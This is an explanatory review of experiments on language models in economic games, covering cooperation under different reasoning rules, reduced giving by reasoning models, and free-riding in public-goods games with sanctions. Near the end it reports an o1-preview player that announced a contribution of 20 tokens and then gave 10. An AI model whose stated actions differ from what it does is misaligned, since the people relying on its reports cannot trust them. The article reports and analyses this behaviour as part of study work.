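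Agents can reach this point while still being wrong about situations that never arise. For example, two players who always defect may each believe that the other would exploit any attempt at cooperation, and never find out whether this is true because neither tries it. The proof requires accurate forecasts only of what actually happens, so it applies even though agents often can't learn everything about their partners. For the same reason, the theorem can't rule out permanent mutual defection.

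### What the theorems assume

The central assumption is that players' beliefs don't rule out anything that can happen. For PS-BR, Kang satisfies this by including the partner's true strategy on the agent's list with a nonzero probability. Play must also eventually rule out the wrong strategies, or leave only those that call for the same plan. If a partner does something that no strategy on the list allows for, the guarantee no longer applies.

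Kang also restricts the class of games, using a condition that compares two payoffs. One is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player, and the other is the highest that the player can guarantee with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both are 5 points. In rock-paper-scissors they differ, because any fixed choice can lose every time, while a random one breaks even on average. Being unpredictable helps in such games, so they are awkward for a theory about players who learn to predict each other.

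### The test on Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang had Qwen 3.5-27B choose moves under three decision rules: direct, SCoT and PS-BR. Under the direct rule, the model picked an action at once, with its built-in reasoning suppressed. Under all three, it received the same game rules, history and descriptions of possible strategies. Two copies of the model played each other 20 times in each game under each decision rule. Every match had 200 guaranteed rounds, after which each further round followed with probability 0.75. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

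Besides the Battle of the Sexes and a prisoner's dilemma, there were three games modelled on economic situations:

- In Promo, two shops do best by taking turns to run a promotion. The shop with the promotion earns 4 and the other loses 1, while both get 0 if they promote together.
- In Samaritan, a helper always gains by helping, but a recipient who can count on help prefers to shirk. The recipient works only if the helper would otherwise withdraw.
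- In Lemons, a seller and a buyer each earn 3 from a high-quality sale. The seller gets 4 from selling low quality, while the buyer loses 1.

In the first experiment, a move counted if it fit either an equilibrium of the stage game or the cooperative plan that Kang had specified for the repeated game. In another, the prompt described the cooperative plan and told the model to expect its partner to follow it, and only moves on that plan counted. The table gives the percentage of rounds that met each standard and Kang's calculation of how much weight players must put on the next round for cooperation to be stable.

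| Game | Weight needed | Any equilibrium: direct | SCoT | PS-BR | Cooperative plan: direct | SCoT | PS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Promo | 0.16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Samaritan | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Lemons | 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

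The prisoner's dilemma paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other player received −5. The threshold is again 0.4, or (5 − 3)/(5 − 0). For this game and Lemons, Kang calculated the threshold assuming permanent punishment, though the plans in the experiment punished for only three rounds. The chance of another round was above the threshold in every game, so a player who expected the partner to follow the plan had good reason to cooperate. With the direct rule and SCoT, the players never cooperated in the rounds that Kang scored.

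Another experiment hid the payoffs. Each player saw only its own points after each round, with random noise added, and had to estimate what each outcome was worth.

| Game, payoffs hidden | Any equilibrium: direct | SCoT | PS-BR | Cooperative plan: direct | SCoT | PS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
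| Promo | 100 | 70.9 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 69.1 | 60.0 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 94.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

PS-BR followed the cooperative plan less reliably here, but still far more often than the other two. Three fully cooperative matches out of twenty would produce SCoT's 15 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Hiding the payoffs may have weakened the case for defection, which is obvious when a player can see them in a table.

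### Who does the planning?

These results are good evidence that looking ahead can sustain cooperation where one-step prediction fails, but weaker evidence that a language model can look ahead by itself. Under PS-BR, Qwen 3.5-27B only picked the label that best described its partner's strategy. A conventional program then simulated the possible plans against that strategy and chose the action. When the payoffs were hidden, a program estimated those too.

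The prompt also made the model's task easier by naming the strategy to expect. Once the model followed the hint, the program only had to calculate that cooperating with a partner who retaliates earns more than defecting. The direct rule and SCoT received the same hint, so the comparison shows that naming a cooperative strategy in the prompt wasn't enough. But Kang suppressed the model's built-in reasoning, so Qwen might have been able to do the calculation itself if allowed to think at length.

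Short-sightedness can't explain the zeros in the Battle of the Sexes. Even a player who cares only about the current round does best by matching a partner who follows the plan, so a SCoT player who expected the partner to follow it should have done the same. The players may have matched on the option that the plan didn't call for, which would count as an equilibrium but still score zero. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether they coordinated.

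### Equilibrium without cooperation

Players can get a perfect score for reaching an equilibrium and still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect score 100 per cent and earn nothing, though they could have earned 3 points each per round by cooperating. Kang's theorem implies that SCoT players end up at this equilibrium, and their score of zero for following the cooperative plan is consistent with this.

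In Lemons, prediction can make play more rational and still leave both sides worse off. The seller gains by offering low quality whatever the buyer does, so predicting the buyer's move doesn't change the seller's choice. But the buyer should buy only if the goods are likely to be high quality. SCoT raised the equilibrium score from 0 to 100 per cent when the payoffs were known. If the players reached the stage-game equilibrium, as the theory predicts, the buyer had learned to refuse to trade. Refusing protects the buyer from losing 1 point, but both sides miss the 3 points each could have earned from honest trade.

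PS-BR doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If the agent is convinced that its partner always defects, its best plan is to defect too. Kang's cooperative results depend on the favourable expectation in the prompt, and the experiments don't show how often agents would form that expectation on their own.

### Playing against a copy

Kang's players were also unusually well matched to each other. Both used the same model and the same decision rule, and the prompt led each to expect the plan the other was likely to follow. A person, or a different model, might punish for longer, forgive sooner or follow no fixed strategy.

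Copies may even have a reason to cooperate that a best-response calculation leaves out. That calculation holds the partner's move fixed while comparing the player's two actions, but a player who knows that its partner reasons the same way may expect both to choose alike. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability s, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs from Akata and colleagues, cooperating then yields 8s on average and defecting yields 5s + 10(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s exceeds 10/13, or about 77 per cent, even in a single round.

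*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a related idea by giving models a score for how similar they are to their partners, and finds that such scores can lead them to cooperate. It also cites theoretical work in which agents whose beliefs about their own behaviour are linked to their beliefs about others' sustain cooperation that no Nash equilibrium would support. Cooperation between two copies of a model may therefore disappear when either one plays with a dissimilar partner, even if the game and the reasoning procedure stay the same.

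## Do models give less in one-shot games when they reason?

A player who meets a partner only once can't earn anything back by giving. A model that gives anyway must have some other reason, such as concern for the partner, a habit of sharing or a misunderstanding of the rules. Li and Shirado tested whether models still give when they reason before choosing. They compared five pairs of models in three cooperation games, and the reasoning version gave less in all 15 comparisons, by 3 to 100 percentage points.

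### GPT-4o with added reasoning steps

The first experiment used only GPT-4o and the four-player public-goods game. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials in each condition. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials.

In the chain-of-thought trials, GPT-4o decided what each step would be. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by roughly 60 per cent, to just under 40 per cent of trials. With 15 steps, it was 33 per cent. The first few steps account for nearly all of the decline, which suggests that GPT-4o chooses differently once it starts to analyse the game at all, rather than cooperating a little less with each extra step.

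The content of GPT-4o's reasoning steps may matter more than their number. In the five-step example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had set no such goal. One example can't show how often GPT-4o wrote such steps, but if it often did, chain-of-thought prompting changed the model's goal as well as how carefully it calculated.

Discarding answers that had the wrong number of steps may also have affected the result, since those answers may have differed from the ones the researchers kept.

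Reflection prompting cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent, to about 41 per cent. The 57.7 per cent must be a relative reduction, because with 100 trials per condition a drop in percentage points would be a whole number.

GPT-4o's starting rate of cooperation was so high that even random changes of answer would have lowered it. If it had chosen its final answers at random, about half would still have been cooperative. With reflection, GPT-4o cooperated 41 times in 100, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. With 15 steps of reasoning, it cooperated 33 times in 100, which is too low to be explained by chance, so long chains of thought did push GPT-4o towards keeping its points.

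### Five pairs of models

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado compared models with and without reasoning, as their developers had released them. Three of the five pairs consist of separate models, and the other two each compare one model with thinking off and on. Each model played each game 100 times. Each cell in the table gives the result without reasoning, then the result with it.

| Pair | Dictator game: average gift out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma: % cooperating | Public-goods game: % contributing |
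|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

Averaged over the five pairs, cooperation fell from 79 to 23 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 76 to 23 per cent in the public-goods game. The size of the drop varied widely between pairs. In the public-goods game, Gemini went from contributing every time to contributing in 2 of 100 trials, while Claude went only from 99 to 93. Apart from Claude, none of the reasoning models cooperated in more than a fifth of trials.

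The DeepSeek pair adds little evidence from the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 trials without reasoning, so cooperation had little room to fall, and chance could explain the drop to zero with reasoning. Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game. A model maximising the two players' combined total would have more reason to give in the prisoner's dilemma, because only that game doubles the gift. DeepSeek-V3 may have recognised the prisoner's dilemma and given the textbook answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

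Claude may have cooperated steadily out of self-interest rather than kindness. The prompts left future rounds uncertain, so a selfish player who expects a partner to retaliate forever should cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the chance of another round is at least one half. In the public-goods game, the threshold is one third if the other three players would all stop contributing after one defection. Claude may have judged another round likely enough to matter, while the other reasoning models may have treated the game as a single round.

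Most of the differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the statistical tests account only for the randomness in a model's answers to one prompt. A hundred answers to the same question don't show what the model would do if the question were worded differently. All ten models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and they played only in English.

### How models divide 100 points

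The dictator game is the simplest test of giving because the partner makes no decision. In the other two games, a model might not give because reasoning has led it to predict less cooperation from the others. That can't be the reason in the dictator game, and the reasoning models still gave less.

The reasoning models gave 28 points on average, compared with 47 for the models without reasoning. People also give about 28 per cent on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning therefore brought the models down from unusual generosity to roughly the human level. Some reasoning models gave less than people do and others gave more, with Qwen3-30B at 10 points and o1 at 42.

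The averages also don't show that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave less in different ways. Li and Shirado report that o1 gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials. It probably split the points equally in the other 84, since that would produce an average gift of 42.0 and a standard deviation of 18.3, the figures they found. DeepSeek-R1's gifts averaged 27.6 with a standard deviation of only 4.2, which means that it gave a smaller amount fairly consistently and nearly always gave something.

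The results without reasoning have broader support than those with it. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models on the dictator game in ten neutral wordings, with ten trials of each. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Most of the models usually split the money equally, and when they didn't, they more often favoured the recipient. Longer system prompts, such as the one DeepSeek uses for its own model, made several models even more generous.

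Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's division changed sharply with small changes in wording. It gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Li and Shirado also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, but with only one wording, so its average gift of 47 points could have been quite different with another.

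An experiment on the inner workings of a model suggests that reasoning doesn't have to favour self-interest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that gave away 46.4 per cent by default. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They told the model to be generous or to be selfish, which moved its average gift to 49.1 or 22.1 per cent, and recorded its internal activity in each case. A tool called a sparse autoencoder broke this activity down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas.
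2. They took the 2,048 features that differed most between the two cases and sorted them by the kind of task in which they were most active. Some were more active in tasks that call for quick association, and others in tasks that call for several steps of reasoning.
3. They told the model to be generous but replaced the activity of one group of features with what they had recorded under the selfish instruction.

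Replacing the features linked to multi-step reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for those linked to quick association. Most of the features associated with fairness, including words such as "split" and "equal", were in the reasoning group, while features associated with self-interest appeared in both groups.

The fairness features didn't fall mainly in the quick-association group, which suggests that fairness isn't limited to a model's quick responses. But Zhang and colleagues didn't have Llama reason at length before it chose, so their experiment can't show whether it would act mainly fairly or selfishly if it did. They also found the features by explicitly telling the model to be generous or selfish, which may not produce the same activity as a free choice.

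### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado used three more games to see whether models would accept a loss to punish unfair behaviour. In second-party punishment, the prompt described a partner who had received 50 points from the model and given nothing in return. The model could then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, it could do the same to a player who had taken points from someone else. In the ultimatum game, the model named the smallest offer it would accept.

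| Pair | Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | Second-party: % punishing | Third-party: % punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

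All five reasoning models punished a partner less often than their non-reasoning counterparts did. When a third person was the victim, three of them punished much less, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude punished slightly more. Those two also required higher offers in the ultimatum game. The other three accepted lower ones, although the changes for OpenAI's and Google's models could be due to chance.

Reasoning doesn't consistently make models less conciliatory in the ultimatum game, where a model concedes more by accepting a lower offer. Differences in the lowest offer a model accepts would rarely matter in practice, because people offer about 40 per cent on average, and the average minimum was below 28 points for every model.

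The punishment results also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning models only maximise their own points. In a single-round game, a punisher loses points and gains none. DeepSeek-R1 kept its points in all 200 prisoner's dilemma and public-goods trials, yet it gave up points to punish a partner in 79 of 100 trials and a thief in all 100. The smaller sacrifice may partly explain this, since punishing required giving up 6 points, compared with 50 for contributing to the common pot and 100 for giving in the prisoner's dilemma. Punishment could also deter unfairness in later rounds, if the model expected more rounds.

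The cooperative or punishing choice was always Option A, so the order of the options could have affected the results. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in a coordination game lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average. But DeepSeek-R1 picked Option A in every third-party trial and in none of its prisoner's dilemmas, so a fixed preference for one position can't explain its behaviour. Nor can it explain the smaller gifts in the dictator game, which has no lettered options.

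### Retests with other prompts and a stated goal

The closest retest, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), explicitly told each model to maximise its own points in four single-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. GPT-4o kept its points in the public-goods game about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in Li and Shirado's version when it answered at once. A giver gets back half of any contribution in both versions, so the difference probably doesn't come from the payoffs.

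The result could come from the stated goal or from reasoning, because Tewolde and colleagues gave GPT-4o a goal and also had it write out its thinking. Reasoning alone might explain much of the result, since GPT-4o's contributions had already fallen to 33 per cent when it reasoned in 15 steps without a stated goal.

Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time in the same games. Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash both with medium reasoning and with an instruction to answer without reasoning, and it defected either way. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning reduces giving. When prompted to maximise its own points, a capable model may identify defection as the best choice without reasoning at length, which leaves no giving for reasoning to reduce.

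GPT-4o didn't always cooperate out of goodwill. It cooperated about half the time in the games other than the public-goods game, and in some cases it worked out that one action was always better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable gains nothing in a game where defection is always better. A high cooperation rate can therefore come from poor strategy, and better reasoning would then lower it without making the model more selfish.

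*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows the effect of a stated goal more clearly, because it tested the goal separately from changes in wording. The models played a collective-risk game, in which players contribute towards a shared target and may lose their remaining money if the group falls short. When the risk of loss is zero, contributing protects nobody, but most of the models still contributed. After the researchers added an explicit goal to the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk, Qwen3-235B contributed far less than before, and Grok 4.20 barely changed.

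Some apparent generosity is therefore a response to an incomplete prompt. A contribution that helps nobody isn't cooperation, and a model that makes one probably hasn't considered what the contribution achieves. Li and Shirado gave their models no goal, so each model had to supply its own. Models that reason may tend to make their own gain the goal. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking models choosing between gambles and sure sums maximised expected gains when the prompt set no goal.

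Rewording a game without changing the goal had little effect in one test and a large effect in another. In the collective-risk game, two rewordings left the contributions of four of the five models almost unchanged. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent when the labels were "Cooperate" and "Defect", but played a noisy mixture when they were "Circle" and "Square". Li and Shirado avoided the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect".

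The amount of context also affects how models play. In *GT-HarmBench*, models played somewhat more self-interestedly when numerical payoffs were added to a realistic scenario, and they chose the equilibrium action about 91 per cent of the time when the scenario was removed entirely. Li and Shirado's prompts contain little besides rules and points, so the same models might give more in an everyday situation. The gap between reasoning and direct answers could also be smaller or larger there.

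### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

A model that gives less might still leave everyone better off, for example by discouraging others from relying on unconditional givers. In their third experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public-goods game for ten rounds. They ran every mix of GPT-4o and o1, from four GPT-4o players to four o1 players, 100 times each. Each round, the players received a new 100 points and were shown everyone's earlier choices and earnings. They weren't told how many rounds there would be.

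GPT-4o started by contributing about 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent. These rates are enough to work out what each player could expect to have at the end of the first round:

| Group | Each GPT-4o player | Each o1 player | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 195 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 176.3 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 157.5 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 138.8 |
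| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 120 |

In every mixed group, o1 finishes 75 points ahead of GPT-4o because it takes a share of GPT-4o's contributions and rarely adds its own. Replacing one GPT-4o player with o1 raises that player's score by 37.5 points and lowers each of the other three players' scores by the same amount. Someone choosing a model to play for them would therefore do best to pick o1, whatever the others picked. But if all four people did so, each could expect 120 points instead of the 195 they would have had with GPT-4o, so the choice of model is also a social dilemma.

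Over the following rounds, GPT-4o contributed less when it played with o1, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset the fall. In evenly mixed groups, cooperation began at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent. Li and Shirado found that o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners at least in the early rounds, but this advantage shrank as total contributions fell.

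After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players had earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players 740. Each o1 player that replaced a GPT-4o player lowered the group's total. These figures appear to exclude the points that players received each round. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so 40 contributions would add 4,000, and 740 points correspond to contributions in 18.5 per cent of cases, close to the 20 per cent reported for o1. With the points received each round included, the groups finished with 7,932 and 4,740. The GPT-4o groups then had about two thirds more, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the fivefold one in the original figures.

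Refusing to contribute was a poor strategy for a group of o1 players, even from a selfish point of view, because each could have earned far more if all four had cooperated. Each new prompt told them that they would play again with the same group, and no player knew which round was the last, so they could not use backward induction to justify defecting. But no player could bring about full cooperation alone, and a player who contributes while the other three keep their points loses 50 points a round.

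GPT-4o and o1 are also only one of the five pairs, and not the most cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93 of 100 single-round trials with thinking on, so a group of four would have started out almost as cooperative as a group of GPT-4o players. Li and Shirado didn't run the repeated game with Claude.

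## Do reasoning-trained models free-ride in repeated public-goods games?

In Li and Shirado's ten-round groups of GPT-4o and o1, players who contributed had no way to make the others contribute. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their players two ways to do this. Players could reward or punish one another, and each round they could choose between a group that allowed this and one that didn't. The paper's subtitle is "Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders in Public Goods Games". Of the three reasoning-trained models in the study, o1-mini fits that description well, o1-preview fits it about half the time, and o3-mini mostly doesn't fit it.

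### Two groups to choose from

Seven copies of one model played together for 15 rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. Every player chose the group with sanctions (rewards and punishments) or the group without them.
2. Every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the pot of their own group. The program multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.
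3. Every player received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning group, players could spend these on one another. A token spent on a reward added 1 token to the recipient's payoff, and a token spent on a punishment removed 3.

If all seven players contribute everything and nobody uses sanctions, each earns 52 tokens, with 32 from the pot and 20 from the third step. If nobody contributes, each earns 40, so full cooperation earns every player 12 more tokens a round.

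A lone free-rider does better still. If six players in a group of seven contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 67.4 tokens and the others earn 47.4 each. A little punishment can remove this advantage. If each of the six spends one token on it, the free-rider loses 18 and finishes with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing everything. But each of the six would rather let the others spend the tokens.

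A punishment also reduces the group's total by four tokens, the one spent and the three removed, while a reward moves a token from one player to another and leaves the total unchanged.

Before each decision, players saw their own choices, payoffs and written reasons from the last five rounds, along with anonymous records of what everyone else had done. The program renumbered the players every round, so nobody could track a free-rider from one round to the next. The published prompts set no goal, and they give the current round number but not the total.

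### Contributions and free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding and contributions of 15 or more as high. The last three columns of the table give percentages of all decisions.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | High contribution | Chose sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 92.2 | 99.6 |
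| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 83.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 76.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 53.0 | 97.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 10.7 | 100 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0 | 42.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 |

All four models without reasoning training contributed more than any of the reasoning-trained ones, though GPT-4o contributed only about one token more than o3-mini at high effort. DeepSeek-V3 contributed most of its tokens and never free-rode. This is surprising because it had seldom contributed in Li and Shirado's public-goods game, where a giver recovered more of each contribution. Its low contribution rate in that game was evidently not a fixed trait.

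Similar averages can also come from different behaviour. o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort both contributed a little over 9 tokens on average. o3-mini gave a middling amount nearly every time, while o1-preview gave either a lot or almost nothing.

The three models that free-rode most did so about as often as they stayed out of the sanctioning group. o3-mini at high effort did each in 29.5 per cent of its decisions. o1-preview stayed out in 52.4 per cent and free-rode in 51.4 per cent, and o1-mini stayed out in 72.0 per cent and free-rode in 69.3 per cent. These totals can't prove that the models did both in the same decisions, but the players' written reasons suggest that they did. If nobody contributed outside the sanctioning group, the average contribution inside it was about 19 tokens for o1-mini and o1-preview and 18 for o3-mini at high effort, close to Llama's.

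So these models may have been willing to contribute only where others could punish them. GPT-4o-mini, however, spent about two fifths of its rounds in the group without sanctions and never free-rode there. Keeping o1-mini in the sanctioning group would show whether it free-rides in general or only when it can avoid punishment, but the researchers always let players choose their group.

### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

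The models fell into four patterns over time:

- **Increasingly cooperative:** contributions rose and stayed high. All four models without reasoning training followed this pattern.
- **Increasingly defecting:** contributions declined to zero. Only o1-mini did this.
- **No change:** players kept giving about the same amount, typically 10 tokens. This was o3-mini at low and medium effort.
- **Unstable:** players swung between cooperating and defecting. This was o1-preview, and o3-mini at high effort.

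Individual players' records suggest that the models differed more in how they responded to the first few rounds than in how they began. One Llama player, one o1-mini player and one o3-mini player at medium effort all contributed 10 tokens in round 1. The Llama player raised its contribution to 18 by round 3 and 20 by round 6. The o3-mini player still gave 10 in round 15, explaining that everyone else did. The o1-mini player had joined the sanctioning group, where other members punished it so heavily that its payoff for the round was about −10.7 tokens. It moved to the other group in round 2, contributed nothing, and explained in later rounds that free-riding there had paid better.

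The o1-preview player also changed groups to earn more tokens. In round 4 it left the sanctioning group for what it described as a guaranteed 40 tokens. It later returned and earned 66 tokens in round 9, including 19 reward tokens from other members. By round 14 it had noticed that a player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token contributed, which makes contributing the selfish choice. Some of its high contributions may therefore not have been cooperation.

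### Rewards where people punish

The human benchmark is an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues report in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023) that it had 84 participants in groups of twelve. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the final rounds 92.9 per cent had chosen the sanctioning group.

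In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007), most people avoided the sanctioning group at first. Those who did join and contribute punished free-riders harshly, which lowered everyone's earnings in the short run. The sanctioning group then became the more profitable of the two, and nearly everyone else joined it. By the end, almost all of its members contributed their whole endowment, and the threat of punishment was enough to keep contributions high. The o1-mini player had the same harsh start but never came back.

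People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, with punishment-to-reward ratios from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at high effort. Llama's ratio was only 0.06, yet it contributed as much as people did.

Rewards are unlikely to explain why Llama cooperated. Gürerk also let people choose between a group with rewards only and a group with no sanctions. Contributions in the reward group started fairly high and then fell, apparently because contributors mostly rewarded each other and free-riders lost nothing by continuing to free-ride. Llama's groups had no free-riders, so they never faced this problem. The results show that seven copies of a model that already contributes will keep contributing. Because every group consisted of copies of one model, the results don't show whether Llama could protect its cooperation against a player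 like o1-mini.

Contributions can also rise without sanctions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had small open models play a ten-round public-goods game in groups of four, without extended reasoning. Seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and contributions declined in only one, although they usually decline among people. When Bin Tareaf added an option to punish, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, and they fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

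### More effort, more giving and more punishment

o3-mini has three effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it answers. This is the only comparison in the study that varies reasoning within one model, and it doesn't support the claim in the paper's subtitle. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. At high effort, o3-mini made high contributions in about two thirds of its decisions, having made none at low effort.

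Its earnings went the other way. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, so players who never punish earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution. GPT-4o, which hardly punished at all, earned 48.1 tokens a round, almost exactly what this formula predicts. For o3-mini the gap is much wider:

| o3-mini's effort | Expected payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Punishments per reward |
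|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.6 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 46.6 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| High | 47.5 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

Rewards leave the average payoff unchanged, so punishment must account for the missing tokens. At high effort, punishment destroyed about 10.6 tokens per player per round, equivalent to each player spending between two and three tokens on punishing others. The players finished with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if they had all contributed nothing and punished no one. Punishment also lowered the earnings of Llama's groups, which contributed 5 tokens more per player than GPT-4o's groups but earned slightly less, at 46.8.

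With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more, punished more and earned less. Among people, early punishments eventually made further punishment unnecessary. The same effect might have justified the cost of punishing for o3-mini, but it did not occur within the fifteen rounds.

The high-effort result is less certain because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview only once each, owing to the cost, while they ran most conditions five times. The 105 contribution decisions in a run are not independent, since the seven players respond to one another and a single early punishment can affect everything that follows. The 29.5 per cent rate of free-riding comes from 31 decisions in one such run, and a second run might have produced a stable group or a complete collapse. The rise from low to medium effort is better supported, with five runs behind each figure, but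 it is less than 2 tokens.

Even the low setting involves some reasoning, and the researchers tested no model with its reasoning removed. The models without reasoning training also had to give their reasons before each choice, and the prompt for choosing a group told them to "reason deeply". GPT-4o still never free-rode, although writing out reasoning steps had sharply cut its giving in Li and Shirado's experiment. The two games differ in too many ways to say why, but writing reasons before choosing doesn't always stop GPT-4o from contributing.

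### The reasons players gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort players' written reasons for their decisions into 15 categories, assigning each text every category that applied. The table gives the percentage of contribution decisions in which each kind of argument appeared. "Any economic argument" covers references to the player's own payoff, equilibrium arguments, and free-riding arguments.

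| Pattern | Fostering cooperation | Equilibrium | Free-riding | Any economic argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly cooperative | 91.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 86.4 |
| Increasingly defecting | 28.1 | 35.9 | 28.3 | 92.0 |
| No change | 72.1 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 40.6 |
| Unstable | 40.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 79.0 |

The researchers describe this as a contrast between pro-social reasoning and self-interested calculation. The cooperative arguments do differ sharply, but the last column shows that the most cooperative models appealed to economic gain almost as often as o1-mini did. When choosing a group, both did so in 94.5 per cent of cases. They differed mainly in their reasoning about how to get a good payoff.

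Llama's reasoning was partly mistaken. In round 6, one of its players wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back fewer than 5 of them from the pot. The player comes out ahead only if contributing brings in at least 16 more reward tokens than holding back would, or persuades others to contribute more later. The Llama player did mention influencing others' rewards, so the argument has some basis, but it nearly equates the group's gain with the player's own. A model that cooperates for this reason might contribute less if it calculated its own payoff correctly.

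o1-mini's argument was sound for a single round. Its weakness was that it treated the low contributions of others as fixed, when the other players were copies of the same model and could see what everyone did.

The classification can't show that these arguments caused the choices. The category "free-riding" means deliberately contributing little to benefit from others, which nearly describes the low contributions it would have to explain. OpenAI also doesn't reveal the longer reasoning its reasoning models produce before they answer, which is separate from the reasons they write. And players didn't always do what they wrote. For example, late in the game, the o1-preview player announced a contribution of 20 tokens and then gave 10.

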